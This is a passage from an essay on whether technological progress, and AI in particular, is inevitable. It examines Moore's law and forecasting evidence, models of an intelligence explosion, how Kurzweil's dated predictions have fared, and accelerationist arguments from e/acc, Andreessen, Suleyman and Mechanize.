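To make a new generation of chips, a company needs new lenses, light sources, chemicals and design software from different suppliers, who have to begin work years ahead. A lens maker that is ready three years before everyone else has wasted its money. In the early 1990s the American Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing roadmaps to tell these suppliers what each generation would require and when. European and Asian industry groups helped write later editions, in which requirements nobody yet knew how to meet were colored red so that researchers could see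 where to work. Governments also helped. For several years from 1987, the US government gave about $100 million a year to Sematech, a research consortium of chip companies.

Robert Schaller, who studied the roadmaps, quotes Moore in "Moore's Law: Past, Present, and Future" (1997) calling the law more or less a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it left the curve. *The real cost of sequencing*, which compares DNA sequencing with computing, also notes that chip makers planned their research cycles by Moore's law. It mentions Rock's law too, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, the cost rises about a thousandfold over forty years, and someone had to approve each factory.

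The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had reached a general version of the idea by studying missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he found that guidance systems became more accurate where the military wanted accuracy and paid for it, not naturally, as many people believed. Airliners used closely related instruments, but once these drifted by no more than about a nautical mile per hour of flight, they were accurate enough for the airlines, which began asking for reliability and low cost instead. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), he applied the idea to chips, arguing that a technological trend can persist partly because the people who produce it expect it to.

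Expectation helps when a technology is physically possible and the obstacle is getting many companies to invest together, but it has limits. The roadmaps of the early 2000s, which everyone in the industry read, projected processors running at more than 10 gigahertz by about 2010. Processors stalled at 3 or 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster ones got too hot.

No single company can stop a self-fulfilling trend, and one that tries will lose customers, so the trend seems inevitable from inside the industry. But if the whole industry came to expect a doubling every four years, suppliers would plan for that pace, and the slower trend would become self-fulfilling too. Competition, the basis of Vinge's argument, therefore explains much of the inevitability that Kurzweil attributes to the curve. The long record is also weaker evidence that the trend cannot be stopped, because it comes from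 decades in which powerful companies and governments were trying to keep the trend going and almost nobody was trying to stop it.

### How well trends predict

Kurzweil's critics often suspect him of plotting only the technologies that suit him. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used a larger sample, with cost and production figures for 62 technologies, to compare six rules for predicting costs. The researchers tested the rules by hindcasting. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date, forecast the later costs, and checked the forecasts against the actual figures.

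Wright's law forecast best. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936, and it holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total built. Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% a year with the length of the forecast. The logarithmic error therefore grew roughly with the square of the forecast's length, so looking twice as far ahead made it about four times as large.

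Moore's and Wright's laws are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially, because total output then doubles at regular intervals and a fixed percentage saving per doubling becomes a fixed percentage saving per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one rule errs badly, the other usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop a technology, because under Moore's law costs fall with time alone, whereas under Wright's law a country that stops building also stops learning how to lower costs. The data slightly favor Wright's law, but they cannot show that building causes the savings, because falling costs also lead people to build more.

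In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015; journal version 2016), Farmer and Lafond asked how confident a forecaster should be. They modeled the logarithm of cost for 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is an average amount plus a random shock that has a permanent effect. Successive shocks in their data were correlated, but the simpler case of uncorrelated shocks shows how forecast errors grow.

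Suppose a forecaster has m years of data and looks τ years ahead, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation K. Two errors add up. The future shocks contribute a variance of K²τ. The forecaster has also misjudged the average yearly change, with a variance of K²/m, and repeats that mistake every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. The typical error is therefore

K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The table is for a cost that has 30 years of data and falls about 10% a year with K = 0.15, roughly the figures Farmer and Lafond found for solar panels. The range should contain the true cost about two times in three.

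| Years ahead | Central forecast (today = 100) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 21 to 64 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 to 32 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 0.4 to 8 |

At 40 years, the top of the range is about 18 times the bottom. A cost expected in 20 years could easily be reached nine years early or late. Correlated shocks make the ranges even wider.

This evidence supports Kurzweil's forecasting more than his determinism. Technologies do have persistent rates of improvement that forecasters can estimate, and a steep enough trend soon outweighs the noise. But the forecasts worked for technologies that people kept making and improving, and the drift in a random walk with drift is a number taken from the past. If buyers, investors or a legislature change the drift, the formula cannot predict the new one.

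### Eighteen times the researchers

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of each technology by the research effort behind it. They calculated that effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

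For Moore's law, the numerator of this fraction hardly changed, because chip density grew about 35% a year throughout. But research effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so by the end each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s. That is a fall of nearly 7% a year, or a halving every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling not only in chips but also in crop yields, in medicine and within most of the companies they examined. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had, if anything, slowed. Research effort is hard to measure, since a chip company's research budget also pays for things other than increasing chip density, but they found large declines in research productivity with every definition they tried, narrower or broader.

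A logarithmic chart of transistor counts shows a straight line, but not the 18-fold increase in effort that kept it straight.

### What the exponent decides

A short equation shows when a technology can keep its own growth going. Let W be the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and R the research effort. Then suppose

dW/dt = c × R × W^φ,

where c is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how much past progress helps with the next step. If φ is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and each advance makes the next harder. If φ is between 0 and 1, better tools help, but less than in proportion. In the simplest equations of his 2001 essay, Kurzweil in effect set φ at 1.

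Hold research effort fixed, start W at 1, and call its initial growth rate g. Dividing both sides by W^φ and integrating gives

W(t) = [1 + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1 − φ))

for any φ except 1, and the ordinary exponential e^(gt) when φ is exactly 1. With φ above 1 the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((φ − 1)g), and W becomes infinite on that date. Here are the results for a starting rate of 35% a year.

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
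|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 1,097 | infinite after 14.3 years |
| 40 | 64 | 792 | 1.2 million | |

All four begin at the same speed. After five years, a forecaster with noisy data might struggle to tell the middle two apart, but after forty years one is 1,500 times the other.

When research effort R varies, the growth rate of W is cR/W^(1 − φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as the technology improves, so the growth rate falls unless R rises just as fast. In that case, for W to grow exponentially at a steady rate g, R must also grow exponentially, at rate (1 − φ)g.

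In Bloom's figures, research effort grew at 6.7% a year and density at 35%, so 1 − φ is about 0.19 and φ about 0.8. The column for 0.8 therefore roughly describes a chip industry that froze its research effort. If it had done so in 1971, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-millionfold, and the chips of 2014 would have resembled those of 1991. This toy calculation leaves out the factories and treats a researcher in 1971 as interchangeable with one in 2014, but it gives a sense of how much of Moore's law came from people deciding, year after year, to spend more on it.

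Shareholders and governments could have chosen not to increase research budgets. With φ below 1, the exponential ends when they stop doing so, even without a ban. The effect would be slow. Five years after a freeze, the technology would be 4.5 times better instead of 5.8 times, and it would go on improving. Stopping it altogether would require cutting research effort to nothing. Budgets grew because better chips sold well and the sales paid for more research. Kurzweil could say that this loop is what he means by accelerating returns, and he would have a point. But the loop's inevitability depends on what customers and taxpayers choose to pay for.

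### Thorstad's objection, and machine researchers

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad used Bloom's results to support his claim that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He thinks Good, Chalmers and Bostrom gave too little evidence that machine intelligence would keep accelerating for a long time. If ideas get harder to find, a machine twice as good at research may face problems more than twice as hard.

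Thorstad adds that research has bottlenecks. If machines did 90% of the work of an AI project instantly, but the other 10%, perhaps waiting for experiments or new chips, took as long as ever, research would go only ten times faster, however clever the machines became. Physical limits and the cost of hardware may also slow progress. He points out that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

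That last argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess's Elo rating system, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether it grows linearly or explosively may depend on the unit chosen.

The best reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find. It holds that AI systems could supply the growing research effort themselves. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but once software can do their job, every gain in its efficiency lets the same computers run more of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics, starting from a growth model that Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. If AI does all the research, effort R equals the amount of computing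 power C times the efficiency W. Put that into the equation above and W appears twice:

dW/dt = c × C × W^(1 + φ).

The exponent has gone up by one. A technology with φ = 0.8, which needed ever more researchers to keep pace, now has an exponent of 1.8 and accelerates on a fixed stock of computers. (Ord also allows for researchers getting in one another's way, which makes the increase smaller than one.)

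The dispute is therefore over whether each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, in which case efficiency explodes. Chips are well above that threshold, with about five doublings of density per doubling of effort. Bloom's figures for the whole American economy imply only about a third of a doubling. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden suggested in 2025 about 1.2 doublings, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either explode or fizzle out.

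Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies here, because AI systems doing research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. In "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, research labor could replace computing power fairly easily, so a large number of AI researchers could make progress without new chips. In a second version, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, research labor could not easily replace computing power. The data did not settle which version was right, which is unsurprising given the small sample.

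Ord points out that the models describe efficiency, or the amount of machine labor, and leave out any rise in each machine's intelligence, so they may understate what is possible. But he also shows that a feedback loop can produce faster-than-exponential growth that never becomes infinite. If dW/dt equals W × log W, for example, growth is double exponential. Growth can reach infinity only if the time from one AI system to its improved successor shrinks toward zero. If every generation takes at least a month to train and test, there are at most twelve generations a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Ord expects a period of super-exponential growth to end when the time between generations can't shrink any further.

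If AI does take over the research, refusing to increase the budget will no longer restrain progress, because growth can accelerate on a fixed stock of computers. The size of that stock, C in the equation, still matters. In the column for φ = 1.2, reading 1.2 as the exponent after automation, the curve becomes infinite after 14.3 years, but with a tenth of the computing power that would take 143 years. People could also keep AI out of some of the work. Ord's options include keeping meaningful human control, limiting how fast capability may rise each month, and enforcing pauses at set levels. Each of these is harder than declining to hire more engineers, and each would have to bind every group with enough computers to run the loop by itself.

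## 2009 to 2026: how the dated forecasts have fared

Kurzweil and Vinge both put dates on their forecasts, and many of those dates have now passed, whereas Ord's mathematics does not give a date for an intelligence explosion. Admirers often cite Kurzweil's record as a reason to trust his curve, so it matters who judged his predictions and how.

### The predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marked 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, which puts 86% in the first two groups. An earlier tally, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, listed 108 predictions from the same book and put 94% of them in the top two groups.

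Kurzweil graded his own predictions leniently. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewelry, and he counted iPods that joggers wore on a sleeve. When a critic objected that displays projecting images onto the eye had not arrived, he answered that a few companies made them and that he had never said they would be common. His wording supports that reply, but read this way, the prediction is much less bold than it looked in 1999. He also gave himself credit for some technologies that were still a few years away, because he had made his predictions by decade.

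Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the model of an AI race, had other people grade Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers rated 172 predictions for 2009 as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people worked with him directly, and a second group took part through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. He told the 34 participants to ignore anything that had changed since the pandemic began, and 24 of them rated every prediction.

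| Marker | Year predicted | Predictions | True or nearly | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The remaining ratings were "cannot decide" or, for Kurzweil, "partially correct". About half of all the ratings for 2019 were an outright "false".

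These percentages depend partly on how the assessor divides the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts this as two predictions, one false and one true, although the true one took no foresight. A good score is also hard to define, because nobody put the same questions to other forecasters in 1999. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance for statements this specific. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment", which seems about right.

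The misses follow a pattern. Five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 received only "false" ratings, and all five were about virtual presence, such as a fully convincing sense of touch at a distance. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Carbon nanotube chips had not arrived by 2020, but speech recognition and live machine translation had become good enough for everyday use a few years earlier, and few people in 1999 would have expected neural networks to succeed.

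Kurzweil's worst dated forecast was in biology. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by about two years over that decade, and he has since moved the date to around 2029.

Two of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true temporarily in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The software had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person. He was roughly right about what the technology could do, but wrongly assumed that people would choose to use it.

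### A human brain for $1,000

The hardware forecast is easier to score. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023.

The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that also runs AI models well, is a good test. It went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, according to Tom's Hardware. Its speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact, and AI models can often run on 8 bits or even 4. The table shows Nvidia's published peak speeds divided by the card's price, compared with Kurzweil's target.

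| Precision | Operations a second for $1,000 | Shortfall | Target reached at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 390-fold | 2037 |
| 16-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 190-fold | 2036 |
| 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 48-fold | 2032 |
| 4-bit | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 24-fold | 2030 |

Kurzweil was too optimistic by a factor of between 24 and 390. The 8-bit row is probably the fairest comparison, because he said he was counting the simple calculations of a neural network. Adjusting for inflation cuts the 8-bit shortfall to about 30-fold, since he plotted his data in constant dollars and $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,650 in late 2022. But chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while his sum counts the pair as one calculation by a brain connection, which doubles the shortfall. The card also needs a computer around it, which adds to the price.

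Much of the miss seems to come from Kurzweil's assumption that neural-network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. On this card, 8-bit operations are only 8 times cheaper than 32-bit ones. His forecast therefore implied that $1,000 would buy at most 2 × 10¹⁴ conventional calculations a second, and the card's 32-bit speed falls short of that by only a factor of four.

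The last column of the table uses the current rate of improvement. The research group Epoch AI took 24 types of AI chip sold between 2023 and 2025 and divided the total computing performance sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on it. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two older estimates that Epoch AI lists are slower, at 2.3 and 4.4 years per doubling.

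None of these figures fits double exponential growth. Kurzweil estimated that computing was doubling about every year by 2001, and the formula he fitted to his data implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2023. The current pace is closer to the two-year doubling he reported for the 1950s and early 1960s. Computing per dollar has improved even more slowly for gamers. The RTX 5090 followed in 2025 at $1,999. NVIDIA rates it at 3,352 trillion operations a second on its *GeForce RTX 5090* page, but that figure is for 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a model. When both cards are measured the same way, the new one gives about 1% more computing per dollar than the old one.

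His forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2010, and the American machine Sequoia did so in 2012. But a supercomputer's speed also depends on how many chips its owner is willing to buy.

### Whether the boom was a bubble

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, his essay of January 2001, Kurzweil argued that the economic boom of the 1990s "was not a bubble". By then the Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, had lost about half its value. He expected internet companies to come back strongly, and he thought share prices overall would triple if investors understood exponential growth. The Nasdaq kept falling until October 2002, when it was 78% below its peak, and it did not pass that peak until 2015. The broader S&P 500 index took about twenty years to triple, an unremarkable return of less than 6% a year.

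Share prices are a poor measure of technology, but Kurzweil also made a claim about the real economy. He wrote that its underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade, and pointed to labor productivity (output per hour of work), whose growth had risen from 1.6% a year before 1994 to 2.4% and was still climbing. The comparison below shows the official US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for businesses outside farming, rounded, next to the path productivity would have followed if its growth rate had started at 2.4% in 2000 and doubled every ten years.

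| Period | Actual growth a year | Growth a year with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| 2019–2025 | about 2% | 11.1% |

For the first few years he looked right. Productivity grew faster than it had in the 1980s and early 1990s, so the boom had some real basis, and the 2001 recession was short and shallow, as he had said future recessions would be. Growth then slowed, and an hour of work in 2025 produced about 1.6 times as much as in 2000, compared with five times as much on the doubling path.

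Kurzweil had already argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality and so understate growth by at least 1% a year. Adding one percentage point to each year's growth raises the total from 1.6 times to 2.1 times. For the forecast to hold, the missed growth would have to be several times larger than that and keep increasing.

He made the same mistake in his forecast for 2009. The New Atlantis cited his prediction that computing would have brought "continued economic expansion", with falling prices spreading beyond the computer industry. In the first half of 2009, the United States was in its deepest recession since the Second World War.

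The economist William Nordhaus reasoned in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2015) that if machines were about to take over most work, productivity growth should already be speeding up. He found that it was not. This test is sensible, but it may give little warning, because a technology that can do a tenth of most people's work barely shows up in national figures, and companies take years to reorganize around a new tool.

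### Machines as intelligent as people

The most important forecasts are still open. Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. *How's that Singularity coming along?* quotes a passage in which he mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid the same charge, he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, by which he meant machines adding a billion times the intelligence of all living people each year. He repeated both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* and again in 2026.

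With three years to go, the first of those dates looks far more plausible than it did a decade ago. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves posed in 1991 (OpenAI, "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", October 2026). In November mathematicians got a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with AI. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes them in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The best models also often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

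AI systems are less impressive at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5% when "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

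A system that can settle famous conjectures but fails at more than half of a set of freelance jobs is not human-level in Kurzweil's sense, which requires it to match people across the board. But the odds of success on those jobs rose quickly, from about 1:39 to about 7:10 in thirteen months. That is a 27-fold improvement, and another of the same size would bring the score to 95%. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. Still, anyone who doubts Kurzweil's 2029 forecast now has to explain what will slow this progress.

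Vinge's forecast is harder to score because he never defined superhuman intelligence by a test. If surpassing people in one important field is enough, machines may already qualify in 2026 through mathematics, well inside his window. If they have to surpass people in nearly every field, four years of the window remain. The Singularity itself has clearly not arrived, since people can still follow what is happening.

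AI came roughly on schedule even though the hardware was far behind, partly because companies spent billions of dollars on computing rather than wait for a brain's worth of it to cost $1,000. Software also improved much faster than chips did. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming was falling five- to tenfold a year. If chips contribute a factor of about 1.5, better algorithms, competition and other economic pressures must account for the remaining three- to sevenfold.

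Kurzweil got one part of the route to machine intelligence right. He wrote in 2001 that computers would be able to read and understand text by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature, which is a fair description of how companies train language models. The route he found most compelling was to scan the brain from inside with billions of robots the size of blood cells. He thought this would be feasible by 2030, but nobody is close to building such robots.

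### Quiggin's postponement

The Australian economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. Most of the article, published in October, is a review of Kurzweil that he wrote in 2005. In the review, he describes how the copy of the book that his American publisher mailed to him in Australia took six weeks to arrive, as it would have for his great-grandfather, although he could download whole shelves of other books in minutes. He argued that people whose lives center on computers see unprecedented change, while progress outside that narrow sector has slowed to a crawl. Productivity figures since 2005 support his argument.

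Other parts have aged badly. In 2005 he reported that the chip industry's plans left room for perhaps a 100-fold increase in computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016, which is twice that increase in one decade. The mRNA vaccines of 2020 call into question his claim that biotechnology had produced nothing remotely comparable to penicillin or the Pill. It is also strange to write that superhuman AI is "20 years away" in the same month that a machine proved a conjecture mathematicians had worked on for 35 years. That forecast is defensible only if "superhuman" means better than people at nearly everything, and even then twenty years looks long.

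Six weeks later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) was more careful. He wrote that AI could grow until it takes over the economy, or it could transform only a few fields, such as coding and mathematics. In the second case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centers. He found this outcome a bit more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure".

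He thinks the answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is ε and the price falls by a factor of k, total spending changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1).

When ε is exactly 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, so they spend the same. Quiggin says ε has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. But AI prices are falling so fast that even a small departure from 1 has a large effect on spending. After a thousandfold fall in price, which takes three years at the top of Thompson's range, spending doubles if ε is 1.1 and halves if it is 0.9.

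That objection is much better than the comparison with fusion, because it could hold even if AI meets technical expectations. Sales pay for research, so customers could slow AI down by buying less of it, without anyone deciding to restrain it.

### If Kurzweil turns out to be right

If AI matched people at every intellectual task in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted in 1999, many people would take that as proof that nobody could have stopped it.

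In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. IBM had hired the team and paid for the special chips, and its managers could have canceled the project in any year, though another group would probably have succeeded a little later. Kurzweil was right that the machine was feasible, that somebody would want to build it and that nobody would object. His success doesn't show whether a ban would have stopped chess computers, because no government tried one.

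A correct forecast is only weak evidence that technological progress cannot be stopped. Suppose that in 1999 Anna thinks human-level AI has a 95% chance of arriving by 2029 whatever governments do. Ben also says 95% if governments leave it alone, but he thinks they could prevent it and gives them a 5% chance of doing so, which makes his overall forecast 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If the AI arrives by 2029, someone who had thought Anna and Ben equally likely to be right should now favor Anna by 51% to 49%.

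Anna and Ben disagree about what happens when governments intervene, so a world in which governments never intervene can hardly settle the question. Anna would have much stronger evidence if governments seriously tried to stop the technology and it still arrived on time.

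## 2022 to 2026: accelerationists and AI companies take up the argument

No government had seriously tried to stop AI by 2022, so people who called it unstoppable could not cite failed bans as evidence. One group looked for evidence in physics instead.

### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

In July 2022 two pseudonymous writers, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It is a founding text of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. "Beff Jezos" turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The argument runs:

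1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more energy and turn it into waste heat.
2. Living things do this well and make copies of themselves, so physics favors life.
3. Intelligence helps living things find new sources of energy, so physics favors intelligence too.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to whichever of them uses resources best.
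5. So the universe favors ever larger and smarter civilizations, and people should speed the process up.

This is a trend argument that relies on a law of physics instead of a historical curve. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics, places the principle at the core of the movement and calls it "somewhat memetically sticky".

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he proposed "dissipative adaptation" in the 2010s. He built on a result about small systems in surroundings of constant temperature. If a sequence of events releases an amount of heat Q, then

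P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where T is the temperature and kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random jostling. A change that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely to happen as to run backward, so the heat works like a ratchet. Suppose a vibrating field shakes a clump of particles. In some shapes the clump resonates with the field, absorbs a lot of energy and jumps to a new shape. It then sheds the energy as heat, which makes a return unlikely. After many such jumps the clump may look as if somebody had designed it to absorb that particular vibration.

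That idea is serious, but it supports much less than Jezos and bayeslord need. The equation compares a change with its own reversal, so it implies that a burned forest will not unburn, but it doesn't imply that the forest will catch fire. When England compared two different outcomes, the result depended not only on the energy absorbed along the way but also on the energy stored in each final state and the barriers to reaching it. In later simulations, England and his colleagues found that networks of springs settled into states that absorbed unusually little energy from the force driving them.

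Even if driven matter always captured more energy, that would not determine which technology develops. A one-gigawatt data center turns practically all of its power into heat, and so do a million one-kilowatt electric heaters. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last for billions of years.

A physical tendency would also not be good just because it was physical. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger living things. Jezos and bayeslord believe that more intelligence in the universe is better, whether or not it is human, but that is a moral premise that can't be derived from equations about heat.

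Jezos and bayeslord make a separate case against regulation. They cite the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness, and conclude that rules making everyone behave alike slow adaptation. This is a fair warning about uniform rules, but it also supports letting some countries forbid what others allow, and Jezos and bayeslord like the idea of many small states competing with different systems of government.

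The *Notes* argue that organizations that use more intelligent systems will win resources from those that don't. This is their most plausible argument, and it doesn't depend on physics. It is the competition argument from Vinge's paper, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Andreessen and Suleyman

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) lists Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints", along with Kurzweil and von Neumann. He describes a "techno-capital machine" in which cheaper goods leave people with more to spend, their spending creates demand, and entrepreneurs meet that demand with new and cheaper goods. He believes this spiral never ends.

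But Andreessen also calls for accelerationism "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", though a law of nature would hold without anyone's help. He complains most about nuclear power, a technology that people did stop. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, but the country had only about 100 that year. Andreessen blames "bad ideas that effectively outlawed fission", and fears that the same ideas will outlaw fusion. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined". So Andreessen is an accelerationist because he thinks that progress is good and that its opponents can stop it.

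The weakest step in Andreessen's argument is therefore his moral claim that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But if a year of extra safety work also cut the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average. The one-half and the one percentage point are invented, and the risk reduction might well be smaller. Andreessen counts only the deaths caused by delay, so he can't show that going faster saves lives on balance.

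Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, came out a month before the manifesto and is much more anxious in tone. Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology to spread because they are useful and keep getting cheaper, and because states want power, companies want profit and researchers want credit. One chapter is called "Unstoppable Incentives". Yet he argues for containment, meaning the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He writes early in the book that containment is not possible, and later that it must be possible.

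The need for containment doesn't show that it is possible, but Suleyman has a better argument in the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest patterns. Governments could use these choke points to slow AI down, though he expects this to work only for a while. He also proposes audits, treaties and much more safety research. In 2024 he joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business, so he has also contributed to the spread he predicted.

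### Mechanize and the stream in the valley

In 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch AI to study where AI was heading, and Fortune reported that the head of a group campaigning for a pause called him a traitor. That October Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, made the fullest recent case for inevitability. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People may put barriers in its way, but they cannot keep it from the valley floor. Their argument, in steps:

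1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies form a tree that people discover and do not design.
2. Inventors often reach the same point on the tree at the same time, which suggests that inventions follow quickly once they become possible.
3. Isolated civilizations arrive at similar technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. People can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages.
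5. AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive than AI that only assists them.
6. So full automation will come, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

The replaceability argument covers the first three steps and the competition argument the next two.

They cite the telephone again as an example of simultaneous discovery, along with two better cases. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminum. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. As with Ogburn and Thomas's list, a set of striking duplicates cannot show how many possible inventions nobody made. Lack of money also delayed the jet engine for part of the seven years between Whittle's 1930 patent and his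 first engine run. In 1935 the Air Ministry declined to pay the £5 fee to renew the patent.

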